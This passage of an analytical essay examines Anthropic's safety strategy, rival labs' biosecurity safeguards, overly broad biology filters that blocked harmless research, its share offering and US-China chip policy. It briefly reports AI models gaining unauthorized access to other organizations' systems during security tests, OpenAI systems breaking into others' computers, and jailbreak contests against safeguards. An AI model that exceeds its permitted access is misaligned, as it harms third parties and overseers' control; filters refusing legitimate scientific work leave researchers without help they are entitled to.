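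In June, OpenAI described those safeguards in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). It trained its models to discuss sensitive biology in general terms while withholding step-by-step laboratory instructions. Automatic monitors blocked suspicious answers, and human reviewers could suspend an account or, in extreme cases, notify the police. OpenAI had already added early versions to o3, although it considered that model below the High threshold. In *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI executive told Axios that these systems needed "near perfection".

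ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user, was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in biology. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent system card* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had chosen to be cautious. Three weeks later, the GPT-5 system card gave the same reason for treating that model as High. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, called the rating of ChatGPT agent a "significant step" in *Risky Business*.

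OpenAI has kept up the practice, giving the same rating to GPT-5.5 and to a version built for life scientists, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*. In August 2026 it also gave that rating to the models it was making the default in ChatGPT, including for free users, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

Google DeepMind sets an early-warning level below each of its capability thresholds to leave a margin for error. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, it reported that the model had reached this level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold itself, and planned further tests. Much like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind now had a model that it could no longer confidently call safe without extra protection.

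xAI released Grok 4 without a model card and published one in August 2025. In the card, xAI described filters that block requests about biological and chemical weapons. These filters work like Anthropic's classifiers in principle, but xAI disclosed much less than Anthropic did about how well they had held up under attack.

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, was an open-weight model, so anyone could download its weights. Meta offered a separate classifier, Llama Guard, but whoever ran the model could choose not to use it. OpenAI released its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, that August. To see what a malicious user could achieve, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology, and concluded that this version still fell short of the High threshold. A developer can use such a test to decide whether to release a model's weights, but cannot add safeguards to copies already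 downloaded.

### Did the rivals follow Anthropic?

Anthropic was the first to activate a full set of stronger safeguards because a model might have crossed a threshold in biology. OpenAI did the same eight weeks later, but it would almost certainly have introduced strong safeguards in 2025 whatever Anthropic did. It had forecast the problem in February, one day after Anthropic gave its own warning, too soon for either to have copied the other. It had also released o3 with a biological monitor five weeks before Anthropic released Opus 4.

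The companies also shared sources of advice. Anthropic developed its account of the danger partly at a meeting of experts organized by the Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI and Google DeepMind also belong. Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that an attacker would probably need to consult a model repeatedly over weeks or months. OpenAI's June plan names American and British government bodies and a national laboratory as partners, but does not mention Anthropic. Anthropic claims that "some companies" adopted classifiers similar to its own, but does not name them.

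Some details point to Anthropic's influence. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten of its questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic had already run a very similar contest, also with ten questions. OpenAI could easily have designed its test differently, so it probably borrowed at least this idea. A month after Anthropic described its controls on outgoing data, OpenAI listed such controls among its own security measures, but many companies use them, so this is weak evidence of influence.

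The decision about ChatGPT agent is harder to interpret. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent analysis, found that the model performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities, yet OpenAI had treated o3 as below High. If the models were about equally capable, OpenAI must have become more cautious between April and July. One reason may be Anthropic's example in May, which showed that a company could apply stronger safeguards to a model without first proving they were necessary. That example also made it more awkward for a competitor to release a similar model without them.

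There are other explanations. ChatGPT agent could carry out tasks on a computer, which might make it more useful to an attacker than its scores suggest. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. OpenAI had also spent the spring preparing its safeguards, and a company may find it easier to admit that a model could be dangerous once it has protections ready.

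Google DeepMind's early warning is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because it came from a procedure DeepMind had already written down. The evidence is somewhat stronger for xAI, which was behind the others and had been criticized for releasing Grok 4 without a model card. By August 2025, three competitors had publicly acknowledged biological risks in their newest models, so xAI would have looked careless if it had described no safeguards. But that pressure came from the industry as a whole, and Anthropic was only one part of it.

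Similar models from the leading companies seem to have reached about the same level of danger within a few months of each other, and the companies responded in similar ways. Anthropic's main contributions were probably its published methods and its willingness to act before it was sure. These may have improved its rivals' safeguards or brought them forward by weeks or months.

### The price of strict filters

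Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, so few users noticed them. That changed in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, the first publicly released model in Anthropic's new, more capable Mythos class. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain a narrow filter was enough. It was worried about well-funded attackers as well as novices, and its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, they outperformed specialized biology models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

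Anthropic therefore redirected most biology and chemistry requests from Fable 5 to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users when this happened. It could have waited for a more accurate filter, but estimated that this would delay the release by weeks or months.

Across all topics, including hacking, fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered a switch, but biologists might trigger one in almost every session. The overall rate is up to 100 times the 0.05 percent of harmless requests that the second-generation classifiers refused, although one figure counts sessions and the other counts requests. The technology had become more accurate, but Anthropic was using it to block a far wider range of questions.

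Users complained immediately, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless work. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs users' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

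Constantin reported that Amodei, replying to a critic in October 2026, said some competitors used the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point for their own models. He cited this as proof that Anthropic makes costly decisions for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, called the filtering "crazy aggressive" and agreed that it had a substantial cost.

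The same fact is a problem for the race to the top, which relies partly on customers rewarding the more careful company. Some customers preferred the less restrictive product, which gave rivals a reason to stay less restrictive. In terms of the earlier example with companies A and B, the penalty for being less careful was negative among these customers.

A more permissive model is not necessarily more dangerous, because a rival with a more accurate filter could answer more harmless questions while blocking just as many harmful ones. Amodei did not name the competitors he meant, and nobody has published a comparison of the companies' filters that would settle the matter. But the market for biology is worth competing for. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for research in biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. The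 later GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63 percent on a test based on real laboratory procedures, compared with 56 percent for the general model GPT-5.5.

Anthropic loosened its own biology filter in August 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it to recognize more harmless questions. As a result, Fable 5 handed about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could now get help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons. But the filter still blocked work that could serve either medicine or weapons, including virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional researchers still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

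Anthropic had said from the start that it planned to narrow the filter, so the change does not show that it gave in to competition, though competition may have made it act faster. Acting faster would be good if the new filter blocks dangerous requests as reliably as the old one, but Anthropic says only that it still "generally" does.

### Access for vetted scientists

Letting trustworthy researchers past the filter is the obvious way to reduce how much it hinders science. Anthropic had a small program for this when it activated ASL-3 in 2025. It exempted organizations from certain blocks after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's rules in the past. Anthropic continued to monitor these users and could turn the filter back on. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that it was also developing rules for giving vetted institutions fuller access.

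Anthropic was slow to give life scientists access to its most capable models. In August 2026, according to *Expanding support for scientists*, it still generally limited researchers in biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus models. It was working with the American government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, with safeguards that permit more biology work, and now offers Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organizations.

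Classifiers screen requests for signs of danger, while vetting checks whether the user can be trusted. Both can fail. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. Scientific credentials are therefore not enough to establish that a user is safe. The cases also give some support to Anthropic's caution, though research that could contribute to a weapon may have an innocent purpose.

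Gounder pointed out that no law required Anthropic to block these users. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, told Common Dreams that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction" (*Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model to Build*, 2026). A legal minimum would also help with the commercial problem, because no competitor could win customers by going below it.

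### The limits of protecting closed models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifier. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, which takes far less computing power than building a model from scratch.

If five equally capable models are available and four have excellent biological filters, a determined attacker will look for the fifth, so the four filters protect the public much less than one would expect from their blocking rates. If the unprotected model is instead a year behind the others, the filters deny attackers a year of progress. The benefit of the filters depends on how far the best unprotected models lag behind the protected ones.

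That gap may be short. Anthropic said in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, about eight months after Anthropic first built a Mythos-class model. That comparison covers only hacking, and models may catch up more slowly in biology. Anthropic also worries that competitors will train their models on large numbers of Claude's answers, which could give those models some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic built a classifier for Fable 5 to detect such attempts.

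OpenAI also raised this problem in its June 2025 plan, warning that other organizations might not take the same precautions. It recommended defenses that work no matter which model an attacker uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and detecting new diseases earlier. Filters on the leading models give governments time to build these defenses, but only while those models stay ahead.

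## What Anthropic told investors and recruits

Anthropic competes for capital and researchers as well as customers. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes Anthropic's public case for its strategy from the document that sets out how Claude should behave, where Anthropic calls the strategy a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier instead of leaving it to others. Investors also wanted to know whether Anthropic could win.

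### The 2023 fundraising deck

In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on slides Anthropic had prepared for possible investors. Anthropic wanted to raise as much as $5 billion over two years to take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries, according to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It planned to build a model, tentatively called Claude-Next, ten times more capable than the most powerful AI at the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. A smaller funding round then under discussion would have brought Anthropic's total funding to $1.3 billion, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*.

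In the deck, Anthropic also predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterward. This gave investors a reason to put money in early and every developer a reason to hurry.

A race to the top is harder to start if companies believe leads are permanent. In the earlier example, company B would match A if the penalty for being less careful was more than 1. If B expects its lead to last and values it at 6 instead of 4, the penalty has to be more than 3.

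The deck's plan to build a model ten times as capable as any existing one is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other statements. In 2022 Dario Amodei had said that the company "shouldn't be racing ahead", and in an essay on its core views, published a month before TechCrunch's report, Anthropic treated faster progress as a real drawback of working at the frontier.

But the deck does not prove that the safety case was insincere. Seeking a lead is consistent with the strategy Amodei later described, in which a company has more influence when it is ahead. Companies also exaggerate in pitches, so the deck is good evidence of what Anthropic thought would attract investors but weaker evidence of what it intended to do.

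It is too early to judge the prediction, which was about the years after 2026, but no single company looked too far ahead to catch in autumn 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of Anthropic's share-offering documents, that the company had struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others.

### The 2025 memo on Gulf money

In May 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI joined President Donald Trump in Saudi Arabia for a meeting with the crown prince. Anthropic's leaders stayed away. Two months later, WIRED obtained a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

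Amodei's reason for pursuing Gulf investment was the cost of staying at the frontier. According to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, he estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and wrote that it would be "substantially harder" to stay at the frontier without access to that money. He wanted to limit the risk by accepting only a narrow, "purely financial" investment.

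The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as admitting that the money would "enrich dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". He concluded that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should benefit from its success. He had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

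The memo is better evidence of Amodei's reasoning than the deck, because he was writing to his own staff. Many of them probably wanted to refuse the money, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Anthropic's need for it to them. The memo suggests that he meant what he said about the frontier and would give up another principle to stay there.

The memo also shows how a race to the bottom can affect a company that dislikes it. If rivals accept Gulf money and use it to buy more computing power, refusing that money becomes a greater disadvantage. However, the standard Anthropic relaxed concerned whom it would enrich. The memo doesn't mention weaker safeguards on the company's models or show that Gulf investors gained any influence over it.

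### What the prospectus says about safety

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share-offering documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Three days later, its research institute published a paper recommending that the world preserve an option to slow or pause frontier AI. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on the two documents, says the share offering "prices the assumption that the machine never stops", but rejects the charge of hypocrisy. A company can consistently build at full speed while asking for rules that would slow everyone. Even so, investors were buying into a future in which nobody slows down.

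Anthropic made the documents public on October 26. They follow a standard form, the S-1, which includes a prospectus for investors. Its section on risks runs to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. In that section, Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and discloses that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests.

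Some of these warnings are more direct than Anthropic's earlier statements. When the company activated ASL-3 in 2025, it said only that it "could not rule out" the need for stronger safeguards. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the prospectus says Anthropic's most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. The prospectus also calls the company's safeguards "incomplete" and says people have got around them.

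Companies have a legal reason to write like this, since investors can sue over a danger that a prospectus left out. Anthropic risks little by listing many warnings, so a long list is weak evidence of how carefully it behaves. The specific admissions are more useful, because a false one could also get the company into trouble.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing still plays the danger down. He points out that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice ("concerns have been raised"), and he thinks it understates how much Anthropic is willing to give up for safety. In his reading, Anthropic wants investors to see both a grand mission and a normal company.

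In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) objects that a prospectus covers only dangers to investors, and calls for a second one covering dangers to everyone else. Anthropic's Risk Reports already do part of this, but without the threat of investor lawsuits to keep them accurate.

Anthropic says in the filing that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. It concedes that their capabilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Critics of the company have the same worry. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI can speed up its own development.

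The filing also presents safety as a business risk. In an amendment on November 2, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" reach the Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes another risk, the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk. Anthropic says in the filing that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or not buy at all.

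This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts large losses for its principles. But it also gives rivals a reason not to join the race to the top, because those that read the filing learn that a company can lose its government business by taking a stand.

### Revenue and computing commitments

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the S-1. The November 2 amendment added results for the third quarter of 2026, which Rijo analyzed in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter totals.

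| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss |

These operating results give a better picture of the business than the $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year. About $72 billion of that loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments, whose recorded cost to Anthropic rose as the company's own value did.

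The third-quarter loss came mainly from $5.0 billion of computing power that Anthropic rented at short notice and $2.0 billion in noncash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Renting at short notice costs much more than reserving capacity years ahead. The rental does not show that Anthropic was rushing to train new models, because it may have needed the computers to serve existing customers, though paying more rather than waiting suggests some hurry.

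Anthropic's longer commitments are far larger. By the time of the amendment, it had signed purchases and leases totaling about $895 billion, almost all for computing and infrastructure, payable over roughly two decades. Spread evenly, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while its customers can cut their spending quickly. Missing a payment on one agreement could put Anthropic in default on others.

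About $121 billion of the total is for Google's cloud service. Google also owns Google DeepMind, so Anthropic is becoming one of the largest customers of a rival it wants to influence. Google can spend its profits from the deal on its own frontier models, so Anthropic could speed up the field this way regardless of how good Claude is.

Nathan Calvin, whose job is to scrutinize AI companies, included the computing deals in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the deals were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. Amodei is right that any frontier developer needs such deals, but they still matter to the argument because a company with large fixed payments loses more by holding back a product.

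### The share sale

On November 10, the day it declared its research threshold met, Anthropic (2026) offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. It expected trading to begin on Nasdaq on November 19 and the sale to close the next day. The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

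Existing shareholders sold only about 2 percent of the shares, so nearly all the money went to the company. Anthropic raised about $79 billion before fees, compared with $56 billion to $62.5 billion under the original terms. Investors paid more than the company had first asked after reading 90 pages of warnings, so they evidently did not expect either a catastrophe or the policy to cost them much.

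Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the sale at $131 billion. Together with the new money, this would cover less than a quarter of its commitments, but more than four years of payments at the average rate. The rest has to come from future revenue or investors. Anthropic could probably afford to hold back a new model for several months while it continued to sell the old ones, but a long halt would be much harder.

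Mills reports the common fear that shareholders will now push Anthropic to put growth ahead of safety. They cannot easily force this by voting. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, and according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company controlled by the seven founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. This protects cautious decisions only as long as the founders want to make them. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Shareholders can also put pressure on the company without voting, because employees own stock and Anthropic may need to sell more of it.

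### Recruits as a source of pressure

Amodei thinks recruitment also puts pressure on rivals, because candidates tell the companies they turn down which responsible practice won them over. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people since its founding and that many came for such reasons.

This works only if the practice changed the candidate's mind, the candidate honestly tells the rival so, and the rival values such candidates enough to change what it does. The last step is plausible because frontier researchers are scarce. But a rival that hears the same reason several times might make better offers or write better press releases instead of changing its practices.

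In the essay, Amodei calls the practice only "X", which makes the claim hard to check, but there is some evidence about particular practices. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that no other company had matched Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns. Employees have an obvious interest in such a promise, and it is easy for a company to make, so if recruits could spread any practice to other companies, they should have been able to spread this one. Either few candidates mentioned it or rivals did not care enough to match it.

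The best-known arrivals of 2024 only partly fit Amodei's account. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned that May, writing that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic later that month. OpenAI also announced a new safety committee in May. Leike's departure may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI was facing other public criticism at the time, and his complaint was more about OpenAI's failings than about Anthropic's practices.

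John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to focus on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and to return to technical research, though he also said OpenAI's leaders supported alignment work. He left Anthropic about six months later. His move shows that Anthropic could attract safety-minded researchers, but it gave OpenAI no specific practice to copy.

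### Who moves and who stays

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. The ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic kept 80 percent of its employees over two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

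Given these figures, rivals probably noticed they were losing people to Anthropic, as they must for the recruitment channel to work. The figures do not show why people moved. Anthropic was hiring quickly and its shares were rising in value, so even people who did not care about safety had good reasons to join and stay. Google DeepMind kept nearly as large a share of its staff without Anthropic's reputation for caution. The figures also date from before Anthropic's large growth in 2026.

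Some people who joined for the mission have left. Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon resigned in September. Individual departures are little evidence about retention in a company that employs thousands, but they matter to a strategy that relies on reputation. If enough former employees say publicly that the company let them down, candidates will stop treating its safety practices as a reason to join.

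Staff who stay can also hold the company to its word. Before the sale, The State of AI, a website, pointed out that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had spoken publicly about outcomes far worse than a financial loss. If Anthropic had played them down in the prospectus, a senior employee's public statements would have contradicted it. In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that concerns about existential risk exist "within our organization". Recruiting people who worry about AI may therefore have made Anthropic more candid, whatever effect it had on other companies.

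### Would the people and money have gone elsewhere?

Critics object that Anthropic's reputation for safety draws people and money into the AI race that would otherwise have stayed out. A researcher who would refuse to work for an ordinary AI company might build frontier models for a careful one. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good, has recommended jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's recruits would otherwise have worked in universities, nonprofits or government, hiring them has sped up AI development and weakened the groups that might have restrained it.

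Supporters reply that most of these people would have joined a less careful company. The argument is convincing for the founders and for later arrivals such as Leike and Schulman, who all came from OpenAI. It also fits Karnofsky's view that AI companies had plenty of other people and money to draw on.

The reply omits what happens to the jobs these people leave. Suppose Anthropic hires 100 researchers from other frontier developers, and those companies fill 80 of the vacancies with people from universities and other industries. The number of frontier researchers rises by 80, even though Anthropic hired nobody from outside the field. Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on how much safer the 100 make Anthropic's models and how much the 80 speed up the other developers' work.

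The objection is probably strongest for Anthropic's early funding. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, led the $124 million round in 2021. He and others like him might have given more to independent safety research if Anthropic had not existed. But that round is less than a thousandth of the $141 billion that Mowshowitz says Anthropic has raised.

Most of the later money came from investors who expected a profit. When Anthropic announced its $65 billion round in 2026, the head of Altimeter Capital, an investment firm, praised its position "to lead the next phase of AI innovation". Without Anthropic, such investors would probably have put much of their money into OpenAI or other technology companies, and little of it would have gone to charities. Anthropic's success has brought charities some new money. The company has promised 5 percent of its stock to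 a public benefit fund, and its matching program adds to employees' gifts.

Researchers could settle much of the argument about people by using Anthropic's hiring records to compare candidates who barely got an offer with similar candidates who narrowly missed one. If most of those who missed out went to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, the supporters' reply would be largely right. If most went to universities and nonprofits, the critics would have the better case. Researchers should compare each year separately, because the people who joined a small research company in 2021 were probably very different from those who joined a $965 billion company in 2026.

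Testing Amodei's claim about rivals would require their records too. Companies often ask candidates why they declined an offer. If several candidates told OpenAI they had declined because it lacked a particular practice, and OpenAI soon adopted that practice but not others that nobody had mentioned, that would be strong evidence for the recruitment channel. The companies could give these records to an independent researcher without publishing names.

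The most useful evidence on investment would be what funds did with the money left over when they could not get as many Anthropic shares as they wanted. If they put it into other frontier developers, Anthropic mostly redirected money that was already going into the race. If they returned it to clients or invested it outside AI, Anthropic made the race larger.

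## Competition with China as a reason to scale

Amodei wants competition among Western companies to spread safeguards from one to another, but he does not expect this to work between the United States and China. He wants American developers to be far enough ahead of Chinese developers that they can be careful. This gives Anthropic a second reason to build frontier models, and it gives every other American developer the same reason.

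### How the position developed

In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should secure its AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the models on companies' servers. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" expanded this into a strategy in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and share the benefits with countries that supported it.

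After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025, Amodei thought American limits on chip exports mattered more than before, although many people concluded that they had failed. In an essay quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, he contrasted a "bipolar" world with a "unipolar" one led by the United States and its allies. He thought a temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI, and that only well-enforced controls could stop China from getting millions of chips.

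Anthropic also restricted its own sales. It already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world majority-owned by Chinese entities. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security told senators that no other frontier developer had gone this far (Chhabra, 2025).

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* again proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips freely and deny them to adversaries. His September essay made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps toward a slower pace. In November he described that step as seeking cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He had stopped asking democracies to scale quickly, but his position on restricting chip exports had hardly changed.

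### Why the race to the top stops at the border

In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, Amodei distinguished competition among Western companies from competition between the United States and China. He said that one law can bind all the Western companies, and that even the threat of a law helps, because a company that looks irresponsible beside a careful rival invites regulation. No authority can bind the United States and China in the same way, and he expected both to build AI as fast as they could.

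He still hoped that safety methods would spread, and said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's. He imagined that treaties or shared goals might make things 10 percent safer, and thought that would be worthwhile. He said that getting two superpowers to pause would require compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, and told advocates of a pause that finding this evidence should be their first task.

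Of the five channels of influence that Amodei later listed, published techniques spread to China most easily. The others have little influence there because Anthropic does not compete for Chinese customers, few engineers are likely to be choosing between Anthropic and DeepSeek, and American laws do not bind Chinese developers.

### The argument from a lead

In the same interview Amodei gave the fullest version of his argument, which has four steps:

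1. If the two countries are level, neither will slow down, because each fears what the other would do with better AI.
2. If the United States is well ahead, it can spend part of its lead on safety and remain ahead.
3. Chip controls widen the lead by slowing China, so American developers need to speed up less.
4. Democracies should therefore keep building AI carefully behind those controls instead of stopping.

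In his example, the United States has a two-year lead and could spend six months making its own systems safe while staying 18 months ahead. If the lead were only four months, the same precautions would put it two months behind. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes the September essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) added that a large lead would make safety talks with China more productive.

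Competition between the United States and China does not show that Anthropic in particular has to build frontier models, because OpenAI and Google would probably keep the United States ahead without it. Anthropic's models may even help China catch up. In September 2026, three American security agencies said Chinese developers were extracting abilities from Claude and OpenAI's GPT models through distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

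### How large the lead is

The lead in 2026 was much smaller than the one in Amodei's example. In May Anthropic put it at "at least several months" and hoped better policy could extend it to between 12 and 24 months. By July the company was warning that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). On these estimates, a six-month delay could use up most or all of the lead.

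*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that this is the wrong measure. It also puts the research lead at a few months, but estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research does not speed up in proportion to computing power, so Parrack estimates that the American company would do research only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. But a company with that advantage could move some of its computers to safety work and still keep pace.

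Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one, and China spends half of its unit on research. The United States could match that research with half a unit and have 8.5 left for running AI in the economy and the military, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. This treats the United States as a single developer. If four American companies each matched China's research separately, they would use two units and leave seven, 14 times what China has left.

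Parrack's case depends on security as well as chips. If China can steal a model's weights, it can close most of the American lead overnight, and Parrack says the leading companies are not on course to prevent theft by a state. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not attempt to prevent it. A slower pace would give companies time to improve their security, so even someone who cares only about staying ahead has a reason to slow down.

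Distillation also means that slowing down would reduce the American lead by less than it first appears. If Chinese developers keep up partly by learning from American models, they will progress more slowly when American companies hold those models back. Anthropic attributes much of China's progress to distillation, so on its own account a six-month delay should shorten the lead by less than six months.

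### Whether chip controls preserve it

Chip controls have clearly limited China's supply of AI chips. One analysis cited by Anthropic expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at Chinese AI companies say the shortage holds them back. They have less reason to exaggerate the shortage than Chinese officials have to call the controls futile.

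The controls also don't fully block China's access to restricted chips. American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which is legal because the controls cover chip sales, not remote use. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he never expected controls to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips. He thought they could stop it from getting a million, because smuggling that many would involve tens of billions of dollars.

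A longer-term drawback of the controls is that they encourage China to reduce its need for American chips. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described how Chinese companies were making their models more efficient while the country tried to build nearly every part of the chip supply chain itself. In 2025, Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the decisive period to end by 2030.

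Much therefore depends on how soon AI transforms national power. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that if this takes a decade or more, the controls will have pushed China toward self-sufficiency for little benefit. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so his joke that transformative AI is "always two years away from being two years away" has aged badly. But faster research does not refute his argument that armies and economies take a long time to reorganize around a new technology, as they did with electricity.

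### Whether anyone has spent the lead on caution

The second step of the argument is that a lead lets companies be cautious, which doesn't mean they will be. By late 2026 there was no clear case of an American developer giving up months of progress because its lead allowed it to.

Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. But OpenAI stopped because its systems had already misbehaved, including by breaking into other organizations' computers. Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos and its November pause on releasing new advanced models were more deliberate. Both held back releases, which is different from slowing the research behind them. In September Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer.

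Anthropic has also not said how much of a larger lead developers should give up. In the May paper, it described a lead of 12 to 24 months as "breathing room" for setting rules, but did not say how many of those months should go to safety work. Without such a figure, developers can argue against slowing down whether the lead is small and they need to hurry or large and they want to protect it.

### Would a Chinese lead be disastrous?

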